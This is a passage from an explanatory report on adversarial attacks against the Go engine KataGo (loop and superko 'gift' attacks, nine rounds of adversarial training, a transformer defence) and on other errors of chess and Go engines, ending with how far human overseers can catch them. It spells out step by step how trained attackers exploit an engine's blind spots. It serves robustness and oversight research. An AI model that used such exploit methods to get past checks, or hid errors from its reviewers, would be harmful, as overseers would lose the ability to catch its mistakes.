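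Pelrine again learned the attacks from game records and played them without computer help. The first took more than 20 attempts against the December network at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the project's commentary on these games, Pelrine finally succeeded by threatening to cut off a string of stones trailing from the ring, with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the string. It still had one move to save the ring, but played elsewhere again. Capturing the string was a large and natural gain in itself, so the threat to the ring did not stand out. This misdirection might work on a person too. The attack with the larger ring was much easier, and Pelrine beat the same network with it on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

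### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also started an attacker from an early stage of the original training, before loops had become its main method. It discovered an unrelated flaw and won 91 per cent of its games against the December network at 512 visits. The flaw involves the positional superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A typical sequence runs as follows:

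1. KataGo has a single stone inside the territory of an enemy group that is as good as dead. For no good reason, it adds a second stone next to the first, leaving the pair with one liberty.
2. The attacker plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would normally recapture the attacker's stone by putting one stone back. But this would restore the board exactly as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
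4. The attacker uses the next move to complete a second eye, and the dead group comes to life.

KataGo could escape the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the attacker has to answer, because the board would then be different. The attack therefore works best when few such threats remain.

In one of the published games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offered two stones in this way, which a human player would not do, but the offers did no harm at first. At move 263 the attacker made an eye at the top of the board, which made the same offer a blunder. KataGo made the offer again at move 344, repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

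One likely explanation is that the network has learned to disregard the superko rule in such shapes because similar ones are harmless in almost all ordinary games, where the rule hardly ever matters. Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions, which no one had known, so the flaw was not a side effect of the seeded training.

More search helps more against the gift attack than against the loop attack. The damage follows within a few moves of the gift, whereas a loop attacker can play the decisive move much further ahead of the capture. The gift attacker's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could carry out the attack only when KataGo played without search. Seeding also worked. After Wu added positions from the attack, the gift attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

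### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Patching the engine against one attack leaves it open to the next, so Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and defence. They began with the network and attacker from the original experiments. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the updated KataGo. This method doesn't require anyone to compose positions by hand.

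KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained on. It rarely won all of them, although the attackers were weak players by ordinary standards. The final version was about 107 rating points weaker than the original in normal play, but still far stronger than any human. The ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, beat it in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

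All nine attackers used loops. The loops differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside, but these differences barely matter to a person defending against them. The ninth attacker also won 36 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so the two defences evidently left some of the same gaps.

An attacker trained against every round of the defence might have an unfair advantage, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new one against only the final version. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, again by attacking a ring of KataGo's stones. It left many of its own stones in atari and then threatened to split the ring, and KataGo filled the ring's last liberty to keep it connected. An amateur could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead. The attacker won 13 per cent of games with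 no search at all, so its success did not come only from looking further ahead. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and its progress had stalled. A second new attacker won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defences. Finding a new weakness takes much more computation than repairing a known one. This favours a developer who can wait for others to publish their attacks, since a developer who wants to find the weaknesses before an opponent does must also run the search.

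### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with the team's vision transformer. The transformer learned entirely from its own self-play games, without seeded positions, and won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. The loss came largely from the Flying Dagger opening, which its training had not covered. With the same number of visits, the transformer lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained loop attacker. As the table shows, retraining the attacker took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. The attacker's share was this high only because the transformer had received so little training.

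The result rules out convolution as a necessary cause of the error, but the type of network may still matter. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might judge loops correctly. Depth should matter less on a small board, however, and their transformer misjudged a loop even on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the engine gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the team changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate dropped to 1.7 per cent.

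The remaining cause they suspect is self-play, in which an engine plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. The vulnerability appeared early in the transformer's training and persisted as the engine became stronger, so self-play at least did not remove it. But the experiment did not compare self-play with another training method.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and one that alternates convolution with transformer layers. Both played the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a loop, with 30 games per opening. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70 per cent of the games and the mixed one in 24 per cent, so architecture can make a considerable difference. The convolutional network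 had learned from human games, so its losses also suggest that self-play is not a necessary cause of the weakness. Large loops are rare in both human and self-play games, which fits the explanation that the networks see too few examples.

Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against their mixed network. KataGo's seeded networks had also resisted the original attacker, but retrained attackers later beat them, so the 24 per cent figure may make the mixed network look more robust than it is.

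### The position in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". The interview is undated, but the interviewer places the attack research "a year or two ago", which suggests the interview took place around 2024 or 2025, probably before KataGo changed its type of network.

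Wu is doubtful because there are so many possible cases. Races between groups can involve shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, ko fights and sometimes three or four groups at once, and any of these can occur together with a loop. With more examples, the network gets most combinations right, but it still fails on some where the loop is large enough and the other details are awkward enough.

Fixes also don't reach every copy of the engine. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes FD3, a network about as strong in normal games as the official ones of April 2025, with a warning that it may lag behind on fixes for particular blind spots. Two networks with the same rating can therefore differ in how easily an informed opponent beats them.

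According to KataGo's training log, the first official release with transformer networks came on 29 July 2026, and these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They entered the main training run on 25 August. By mid-September the developers thought that training problems were still limiting the transformers' strength. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, switched to the new design and reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no results for loops. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on loop positions. Tseng and colleagues' transformer gives reason to doubt that the new architecture alone removes the weakness, though KataGo's networks have had far more training.

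Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best engines by playing dumb. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news item, the method is to play messy, apparently senseless moves that draw the engine along until it is worn down. Ke claimed that it works even when the engine starts with nine extra stones, and said that players who win this way have found a bug rather than won by real strength. The account resembles the loop attack, including in its claim that weak programs found the method before people copied it. But the item does not mention loops, name a current engine or give any games, so it does not show whether the latest networks are vulnerable.

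In ordinary play, the best human player needed a head start to compete with KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap when he played it in July 2026. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how Shin lost the first game. He said KataGo's third move was a complete surprise that made all his earlier preparation worthless, and a small slip in the middle game proved decisive. Shin recovered to win the match 2–1. Ke, by contrast, describes giving the engine a far larger handicap and winning by playing strangely.

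### Did the defences fail or raise the price?

The defences did increase the computation needed to train an attacker from scratch against an engine that searches deeply. The original attacker took 2,223 processor-days to train and won 97 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. The fresh attacker trained against the nine-round engine took 1,401 and almost never won at that setting. The ninth attacker in the series did win at that setting, but the training behind it took 7,337 processor-days, more than three times as many as the original. Against the seeded networks, however, an attacker can build on earlier ones, and defeating the May 2024 network took only 293 more processor-days.

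Training a Go engine against a fixed attack quickly protects it from that attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks could perhaps protect it fully. This would require a more efficient way to find attacks. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the engine keep learning while someone tries to exploit it.

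It would be hard to know when the collection was large enough, because an attacker can fail even when loopholes remain. In rounds five, six and eight, the new attackers fared poorly once KataGo searched even 16 positions per move. The ninth attacker then beat the versions of KataGo from those rounds as well, even when they searched 4,096 positions per move. The earlier attackers had probably become stuck on poor methods.

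All three defences failed by the standard of human robustness. An amateur who looks at the right part of the board can avoid these blunders virtually every time, and someone who understands one loop attack will almost certainly recognise the others, whereas KataGo had to learn each variant separately. An overseer who knows about loops therefore has an advantage over the engine. That knowledge would not have helped with the gift attack, because nobody knew that KataGo's harmless-looking gifts were worth watching until the attacker found it.

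## Other errors of strong chess and Go engines

Researchers found the loop and gift errors by training attackers to look for them. People have found other errors in ordinary games, in positions composed to confuse a computer, and by comparing engines with exact solvers. Some happen because the search misses that a position will never change, others because a structure was too rare in the training games or because two moves are so close in value that the engine's estimates cannot separate them. A strong human sees the right answer at once in some of these cases and would do no better than the engine in others.

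### The horizon effect

A chess engine that searches a limited number of moves ahead can mistake delaying a loss for preventing it, an error the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in the 1970s. For example, an engine might search six half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) when its bishop is trapped and will be captured on the fourth. The engine can delay the capture by offering a pawn that the opponent has to take first. Each offer uses up two half-moves, so two offers push the loss of the bishop to the eighth half-move, beyond the end of the search. A club player would see that the bishop is still trapped, but the engine calculates that giving up two pawns saves it, and in the game loses all three pieces.

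The effect can also mislead people who trust an engine. In game eight of the 2004 world championship against Peter Leko, Vladimir Kramnik followed preparation that an engine had rated as winning for him. A deeper search showed that Leko's mating attack was stronger than Kramnik's advancing pawn. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) cites the game and notes that today's engines solve the position easily. Searching deeper fixes this kind of error because the decisive event is a fixed number of moves ahead.

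### Fortresses

In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the other side cannot break through. Under chess's fifty-move rule, either player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If the search stops before a draw can be claimed, the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of every line, so the engine reports a large advantage. Searching more lines does not help if the engine misjudges the position at the end of each one.

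The best-known example comes from the Penrose Institute, which the physicist Roger Penrose founded to study human consciousness. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reproduces the position. White has only a king and four pawns, against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are walled in on the left side of the board, and only the bishops can move. All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can never attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares, or the white king if it stays on light squares. White can draw by moving the king between light squares, as long as White does not capture a rook or advance the pawn that shuts in the black king.

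Most chess players can work this out quickly. The engine Fritz 13 rated Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put the lead at 24.91 after searching 34 half-moves deep. The extra bishops make no difference to a person, but when ChessBase's editor, Frederic Friedel, removed two of the bishops, Fritz reported a draw within seconds.

The institute suggested that such puzzles might reveal something about the human mind that computers lack. The position is weak evidence for that, because engines misjudge it but still draw. Penrose later acknowledged this in an explanation quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020). The only programs that lost were some on low skill settings, which refused to repeat moves and gave away their bishops. By the minimax standard, an engine that reports the wrong value but plays a sound move has made no error, but the reported value would still mislead an overseer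 who relied on it. Friedel proposed a better test, a 1992 study in which White is eight pawns behind and can draw only by sacrificing more. Friedel says engines choose the wrong plan in that position and lose.

Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, assembled 53 such positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them and other blocked positions. An engine passed a position if its estimate after searching was close enough to the true result. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero passed 3.64 per cent of them. The team then started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and the rate rose to 96 per cent. It reached 100 per cent after further changes, the last of which was to start some games with the fifty-move count already well advanced, so that the draw was closer. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the puzzles pose no fundamental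 or incomputable problem, and that AlphaZero failed them because it had not met such positions in its own games.

The training did not carry over far, however. A version trained on 36 of the positions solved 15 of the other 17 when the training set included variations of them. When the team withheld the original Penrose position and all its variations, the program solved only 2 of 17. Similarly, training KataGo on one variant of the loops did not protect it from the next.

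Fortresses also arise in real games between engines. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a tournament game in which Leela, using a transformer network they had trained, built a fortress against Stockfish from a position they consider lost. At one point, only a king move to g7 held the draw. Without any search, their largest network gives that move a policy probability of 92.8 per cent and puts the chance of a draw at 76.3 per cent. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated itself 7 pawns ahead. A value of 3 normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, and Stockfish's estimate stayed above that for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. If Leela's earlier position was lost, Stockfish must have missed a win, so its misjudgement may have lost it half a point.

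In another game, Leela advanced a pawn to b4 and trapped Stockfish's rook on b3. Stockfish's estimate did not favour Leela until several moves later. To check whether their network had responded to the trap itself, Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn on b2, without which the trap fails. The network's probability for the move to b4 fell from 37 to under 5 per cent.

Leela may be worse at such positions in general than these two games suggest. On the 53 positions of Zahavy and colleagues, a fully trained AlphaZero got 45 per cent right with 100 million simulations, and Stockfish 15 got 57 per cent right with 20 minutes per position. The forum post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* shows a locked position that Stockfish rates as winning until the fifty-move limit is near. According to the post, Leela does no better on positions of this type.

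Humans can misjudge fortresses too. In *Man and machine* (2025), the English grandmaster and columnist Luke McShane discusses a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress. Stockfish had rated its own position as practically won, and it played on until move 132 before the game was drawn. McShane writes that humans can readily see why Stockfish, as White, cannot break through. But he also describes a 1970 game in which Laszlo Hazai, who was losing, offered his queen for a knight. Arshak Petrosian took it, and Hazai sealed the board and drew. Many engines fall for the same trap, according to Zahavy and colleagues. Petrosian failed to foresee a fortress, and foreseeing one is much harder than recognising one that is already built.

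Stockfish's developers could have dealt with fortresses earlier. A commenter on the forum post explains that they accept a change only if it does well enough over a large number of test games, and that fortress detection had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Crystal, a variant of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, passed on 54 per cent of the 53 positions at two minutes each, compared with 42 per cent for Stockfish 15. At 20 minutes each, its lead shrank to two percentage points. Because the developers chose changes by their average results, they left a known error in place for years that rarely affected those results.

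Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in January 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". It adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search. The notes for Stockfish 19 list no further change of this kind. Nobody appears to have published a test of either version on the Penrose position or the set of 53, so it is unclear how many of these positions current engines judge correctly. Older results show that the Penrose draw is easy to hold and that a long search solves more than half of the set. A team of differently trained AlphaZero players also solved two of the Penrose positions.

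### Ladders, a 300-year-old problem and AlphaGo's lost game

The ladder is one of the first things a Go beginner learns. Black puts a white stone in atari, which means Black could capture it on the next move. White extends, and the two stones now have two liberties. Black fills one of them, so White is in atari again and must extend again. The chase runs diagonally across the board until White reaches the edge and loses the whole string. But if another white stone is already in the path, the string connects to it and escapes, and Black is left with many weak stones.

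A ladder in Go is a chase that runs diagonally across the board, and a stone on the far side can decide its outcome. A human player can follow the diagonal by eye and check what stands on it, while an engine may need to search dozens of moves. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, and players often saw early public engines such as Leela Zero misread them. Strong players rarely play a ladder out because both sides know how it ends, so their games contain few long chases. This may be why networks were slow to learn them.

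Wu gave KataGo's network an extra input that marks the stones a ladder can capture. This fix was possible because an ordinary program can work out a ladder exactly and pass the answer to the network. Wang and colleagues list the input among KataGo's hand-made features and say that KataGo's modifications protect it from some weaknesses of earlier engines.

Errors on Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, are much harder to repair this way. The problem fills the whole board and contains a hanezeki, a rare standoff in which more than a dozen connected stones are in atari but the opponent would lose a larger race between groups by capturing them too early. In the Go Magic interview, Wu calls an ordinary engine "basically hopeless" on this problem, since a group in atari would be easy to capture in almost any other position.

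Wu therefore trained a version of KataGo on the problem. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about 70 per cent of its self-play games started from the problem's initial position or from variations that people and the engine had explored. The rest were ordinary games, to preserve its general skill. Within a week it had found moves that Wu had not seen in any human analysis. Volunteers continued the training, and after eleven months one of them, Friday9i, announced in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that the problem was "(probably)" solved. The main line ran to 205 moves and gave White a one-point win.

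The website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 reports that KataGo found this line in under four months and did not change it over the next seven, though a crucial move may still be missing. The site's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) describes work since then on side variations. No exact solver has confirmed the result.

Strong human players don't see the solution to problem 120 either, and people have argued about it for centuries. But a person who has grasped the hanezeki once can keep it in mind while reading the next variation, which an ordinary engine cannot do. The site's *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)* compares the engine to a patient who remembers the distant past but can't form new memories, because the network does not learn from what it finds during a search. Wu thinks that for a while human and engine analysis together did slightly better than either alone.

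The cause of the most famous collapse by a Go engine is less certain. In March 2016, AlphaGo won the first three games of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the time. At move 78 of the fourth game, Lee wedged a white stone between black stones in the centre. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. In KataGo's search formula, an unvisited move with that probability would get a bonus of only 0.035 after 100,000 walks, so the search could easily leave it unexamined.

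Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said at the time that AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that lost points for nothing, and it resigned after move 180. Commentators saw at once that these later moves were bad, and any strong player would have avoided them. The error at move 79 was subtler, and strong players needed time to find it. Few had expected Lee's wedge, which later analysis suggested should have failed against the best reply.

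### Comparisons with perfect play

Engines' games against themselves prove that they make errors. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that perfect players would get the same result every time from the same starting position, but in self-play both Black and White win games. To find out which moves were wrong, researchers need positions with exact solutions.

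Chess tablebases give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces, so they can be used to check an engine's moves. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every position in nine types of three- and four-piece endgame where the choice of move could change the result. Without search, Leela's strong network made mistakes in about 0.23 per cent of the four-piece positions. With 400 simulations per move, it made no mistakes with three pieces and 714 in 20.6 million positions with four, or about one in 29,000. In queen against rook, the remaining mistakes occurred only where the outcome was many moves away.

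In one position, advancing a pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 only draws. Leela's policy output slightly favoured the pawn move, at 0.356 against 0.348. Its value output favoured the king move, at 0.146 against 0.105, which led Leela to choose the king move in searches of up to 1,600 simulations. A short search was therefore worse than none. By 2,200 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm that the pawn move wins, and from 2,700 on Leela played it. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

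Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, looked for mistakes that a person would avoid in won endings where the weaker side has only a king and a pawn. A human player who can capture the pawn usually does. In the ending of queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of the positions Stockfish misplayed and 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly. Stockfish therefore erred in about 0.4 per cent of positions with an attacked pawn and 0.08 per cent of the others.

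This is limited evidence of an alien error. In six of the other seven endings, an attacked pawn was less common among Stockfish's mistakes than among its correct moves. Sadmine and colleagues also ran Stockfish without search and capped its rating at 2850, far below its full strength. When allowed to search as few as 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four sets that the team retested.

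Go has no endgame tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some endgames split into small regions that do not affect one another, and a solver can analyse each region and combine the results. A common region is a corridor, a dead-end row of empty points next to White's territory. If the corridor has $n$ points, White can close it and keep $n-1$ of them, or Black can push in and leave a corridor of $n-1$ points. The average result for White is

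$$m_n = \frac{(n-1)+m_{n-1}}{2}, \qquad m_1 = 0$$

and a move by either side changes it by $1-2^{-(n-1)}$ points. This is 0.5 for a corridor of two points, 0.75 for three and 0.875 for four. The longer corridor is always the better move, but by less and less.

Even so, the order in which a player closes the corridors can decide the game. Suppose White is to move and there are three corridors, one with three points and two with two points each. If White closes the long one first, White keeps two points there. Black then pushes into one of the short corridors, and White closes the other for a third point. If White closes a short one first, White gets one point and Black pushes into the long corridor, which leaves two short ones. White can close only one of them and ends with two points instead of three, which loses a game that White should win by half a point.

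*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 problems from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point. The paper also tested KataGo on versions of these problems with more clearly separated regions, positions from the solver's perfect games, and simplified versions of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a move that kept the best result.

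| Positions | Number | Without search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Separated versions | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have several winning moves. In matches from the perfect-game positions, KataGo, using 500 visits per move, kept its win against the exact solver 90.8 per cent of the time. Haque, Husna and colleagues report 109 wins and 11 losses, though they say the search used 100 visits. The solver won all 120 matches when it played the same side.

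More search did not reliably help on the hard problems. Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400, and the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In problem C.3, only a move at K1 wins. KataGo never chose it, even with 200,000 visits, and switched between three losing moves. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, when the true figure was 100. In the separated version of C.11, it found a winning move at P9 after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move at C5 with more search. All the candidate moves had high estimated win rates, including the losing ones, so small changes in the estimates determined which move ranked first.

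Husna and Müller attribute many of the mistakes to long corridors of similar value. The network has not learned their exact order and often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less. In most games this does not change the result. On the simplified versions of C.11 where one move gained more than any other, KataGo with 100 visits chose that move only 74 per cent of the time, yet its choice kept the win every time. Its training gives little weight to extra points in a won game.

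A strong player would probably not find K1 by intuition either. People can solve these problems by calculating with the theory in the book. Competent humans would make this error too, so it is not alien in the way the loop error is.

### Which errors a person could catch

In the Penrose position, a person can point to the walled-in pieces and explain the draw in a sentence. A misread ladder is equally easy to explain, since the ladder depends on whether a stone stands in its path. An overseer has a fair chance of catching errors like these, even if the engine is far stronger. But in problem C.3, the losing moves look like ordinary endgame moves, and more search by the same engine would not expose them.

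Striking errors and errors that only a solver could find can both lose a game. If human reviewers had been the only check on KataGo in its matches against the solver, they would probably have approved most of the moves that lost those 11 games. Their review would also have made the engine look safer than it is, because they would not have recorded the errors they missed. For the same reason, a list of known engine errors will overrepresent striking errors and underrepresent those that only a solver could find.

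An odd-looking move can also be right. A reviewer who rejected Leela's queen sacrifice in the 2025 game would have given up the draw. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a version that could look up only some positions in a tablebase. When it had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it might give away a piece to reach a smaller endgame that the tablebase listed as won. The move kept the win in theory, but with only partial help from the tablebase afterwards, the engine sometimes failed to win. A person could easily see that the move was strange, but needed the tablebase to know whether it was a mistake.

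## How human experts err and how far their errors overlap with those of engines

A person checking an engine's moves can correct a mistake only in a position the person would have judged better than the engine. How often that happens depends on which positions each gets wrong. Online chess servers and Go archives hold millions of human decisions, and exact solvers or strong engines can check them for errors.

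### Skill, time and difficulty in chess endings

A chess player may err because of limited skill, too little time or a hard position. Anderson and colleagues set out to separate these causes in the endgame decisions they had labelled with a tablebase. Only the online games had clock times, and from those they used games in which each player had three minutes in total.

Their basic measure of difficulty, blunder potential, requires no chess knowledge beyond the tablebase. If a position has $n$ legal moves and $b$ of them are errors, its blunder potential is $\beta = b/n$, the chance that a random move is an error. A position with 20 legal moves, 18 of which throw away the win, has a blunder potential of 0.9.

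Human error rates rise steadily with blunder potential. They roughly match those of an imaginary player who moves at random but is $c$ times more likely to pick any given sound move than any given error:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best-fitting value of $c$ is about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives error rates of 6 per cent for the online players and 1 per cent for the tournament players. At 0.9, the rates are 38 and 8 per cent.

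Differences in difficulty outweighed very large differences in skill. Among online players rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest erred less often at any given blunder potential than the strongest did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher. By the Elo formula, a player with that 600-point advantage should score about 0.97 points per game against the weaker player. Even players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than 1200-rated players did at 0.3.

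Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to guess whether a player had erred, using a set of decisions of which exactly half were errors. Blunder potential alone gave 73 per cent correct guesses, and a fuller set of difficulty measures gave 75. The players' ratings alone gave 55 per cent and the time left gave 53, and adding either to the difficulty measures did not improve the guesses. Skill still mattered among decisions from the same position, where the player's rating alone gave 62 per cent.

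Having more time left on the clock made little difference beyond ten seconds, but the error rate rose sharply below that. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left, in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4, erred less often than players rated 1800 with most of a minute left and a blunder potential of 0.8. Players who spent longer on a move also erred more often, even in the same position, probably because people think longest when they do not know what to do. These were all very fast games, so the results are weak evidence of what an hour of thought would achieve.

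In several of the most common positions, stronger players erred more often than weaker ones. In the published examples, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so had no tactical reason to give the win away. Anderson and colleagues offer no explanation. Stronger players may be applying a general rule that fails there, as the rule of thumb for false eyes fails on loops in Go, but nobody has tested this. The highest-rated person available is therefore not always the best judge of a particular position.

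People are only moderately good at telling where other people will go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 visitors from chess forums saw pairs of endings, with the players' ratings and clock times, and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program. The program had the tablebase's count of the errors available in each position, an advantage that a human overseer usually lacks.

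### Positions that only the engine finds equal

Counting the losing moves ignores how tempting each one looks to a person. Maia, a family of neural networks for chess, addresses this by predicting the move a player of a given rating will make, good or bad. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) reports that the original Maia project also tried to predict the positions in which players as a group tend to blunder. A related model, Allie, also predicts how long a player will think. When such predictions succeed, the errors follow from the position and the player's level rather than from chance. A model of this kind could in principle warn overseers about positions they are likely to misjudge.

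An engine's evaluation gives no such warning. Park studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated as equal, to within a tenth of a pawn, after a search 28 half-moves deep. The study included only positions that players on the website Lichess reached often, and these occurred 16.1 million times in total in October 2025. Park compared White's actual results from each position with the results that the players' ratings predicted. If the positions were also equal for people, the differences should have been only noise.

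Park divided the players' accounts into two groups with no accounts in common and measured each position's skew (its average departure from the predicted result) in each group. The slope relating one group's skews to the other's would be 1 if they carried over in full and 0 if they were unrelated. Park found a slope of 0.69 after removing whatever was common to a whole opening. The slope rose to 0.94 for the most popular positions, where the measurements are least noisy, and the same pattern appeared in games from June 2026. The side that did worse than predicted also thought longer.

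The typical skew is small, about two percentage points of White's score. Players also choose their openings, so those who enter a particular line may know it better than their rating suggests. Park leaves the question of cause to a planned randomised study. Stockfish may still be right about these positions, because a position can be a draw with perfect play and still give one side more chances to go wrong. But the engine's number doesn't show an overseer which side is harder for a person to play.

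### What Go professionals have learned from engines

Human errors change as people study, and since 2017 Go professionals have studied with engines far stronger than themselves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100, and any other move loses a point for each percentage point it takes off the estimated chance of winning. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game.

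The average quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong engines in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the novel move in each game, the first one that made the game differ from every earlier game in the collection. Quality rose by about 0.6 points for other moves and 1.1 points for novel ones. Before the engines, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were about 0.1 points worse.

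Professionals might simply have memorised engine moves. Shin and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because quality also rose in three cases that memory should not cover:

- moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, which make up about 60 per cent of the total
- moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21
- replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line

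A competitive Go player disputes this reading in the essay *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. Go players memorise sequences for single corners or sides, which hardly affect one another early in the game. One of the player's own practice games stopped matching any game in a large database at move 7, but by move 36 both players had still played only moves they had memorised in their local setting. Early positions also tend to offer ten or more moves that are about equally good, and professionals know many of them, so a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be memorised too. The essay adds that an earlier study by a related group found no improvement after move 60, when most games are decided.

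The essay's objection largely invalidates the three tests, but it does not show that professionals learned only sequences. Its own account of the quality score also reveals a weakness in its evidence for stagnation later in the game. Early on, a one-point mistake can lower the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, while in a nearly decided game it has almost no effect. A real improvement late in the game would therefore be hard to see on this scale.

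If the gains do come from copying, they are a problem for oversight, because people who play more like the engine will share more of its errors. The moves are scored with KataGo, so a professional who adopts an engine's move gets a good score even if the engine is wrong about it.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found a change in professional play that does not depend on whether the moves were good. They place a stone at random on a board and record how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area shifts. Areas are linked if their forecasts shift together, and the link is stronger if they are close to each other. They call the overall strength of this network of links strategic tension. It is high when many groups and areas are unsettled and depend on one another.

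Tension in professional Go games rose over the period 1980–2026, peaking in 2016–2019. General improvement probably didn't cause the rise, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners get into tangled local fights, while experts leave several parts of the board open at once. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from engines. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so something else probably contributed at first.

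Their comparison also shows that error rates taken over whole games can easily mislead. They counted as an error any move that loses at least three points by KataGo's estimate. Up to the point where either side's chance of winning first passed 90 per cent, professionals erred on 4.4 per cent of moves and programs in computer tournaments on 2.1 per cent. Over whole games, the rates were 5 per cent for professionals and 21 per cent for programs, because programs give away points in games that are already won and play on in lost ones, where professionals resign.

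Professionals made almost no large errors in the first 40 moves of these contested games. Their rate rose to between 5 and 10 per cent in the middle game and approached 15 per cent around moves 170 to 190, perhaps because of tiredness, complexity or time pressure. The programs' rate stayed low throughout, but few of their later moves entered the comparison because their games were usually decided early. The programs also ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, and KataGo's evaluations may favour programs built like it. The 2.1 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of a top engine's error rate, which is probably lower by ordinary standards.

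### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

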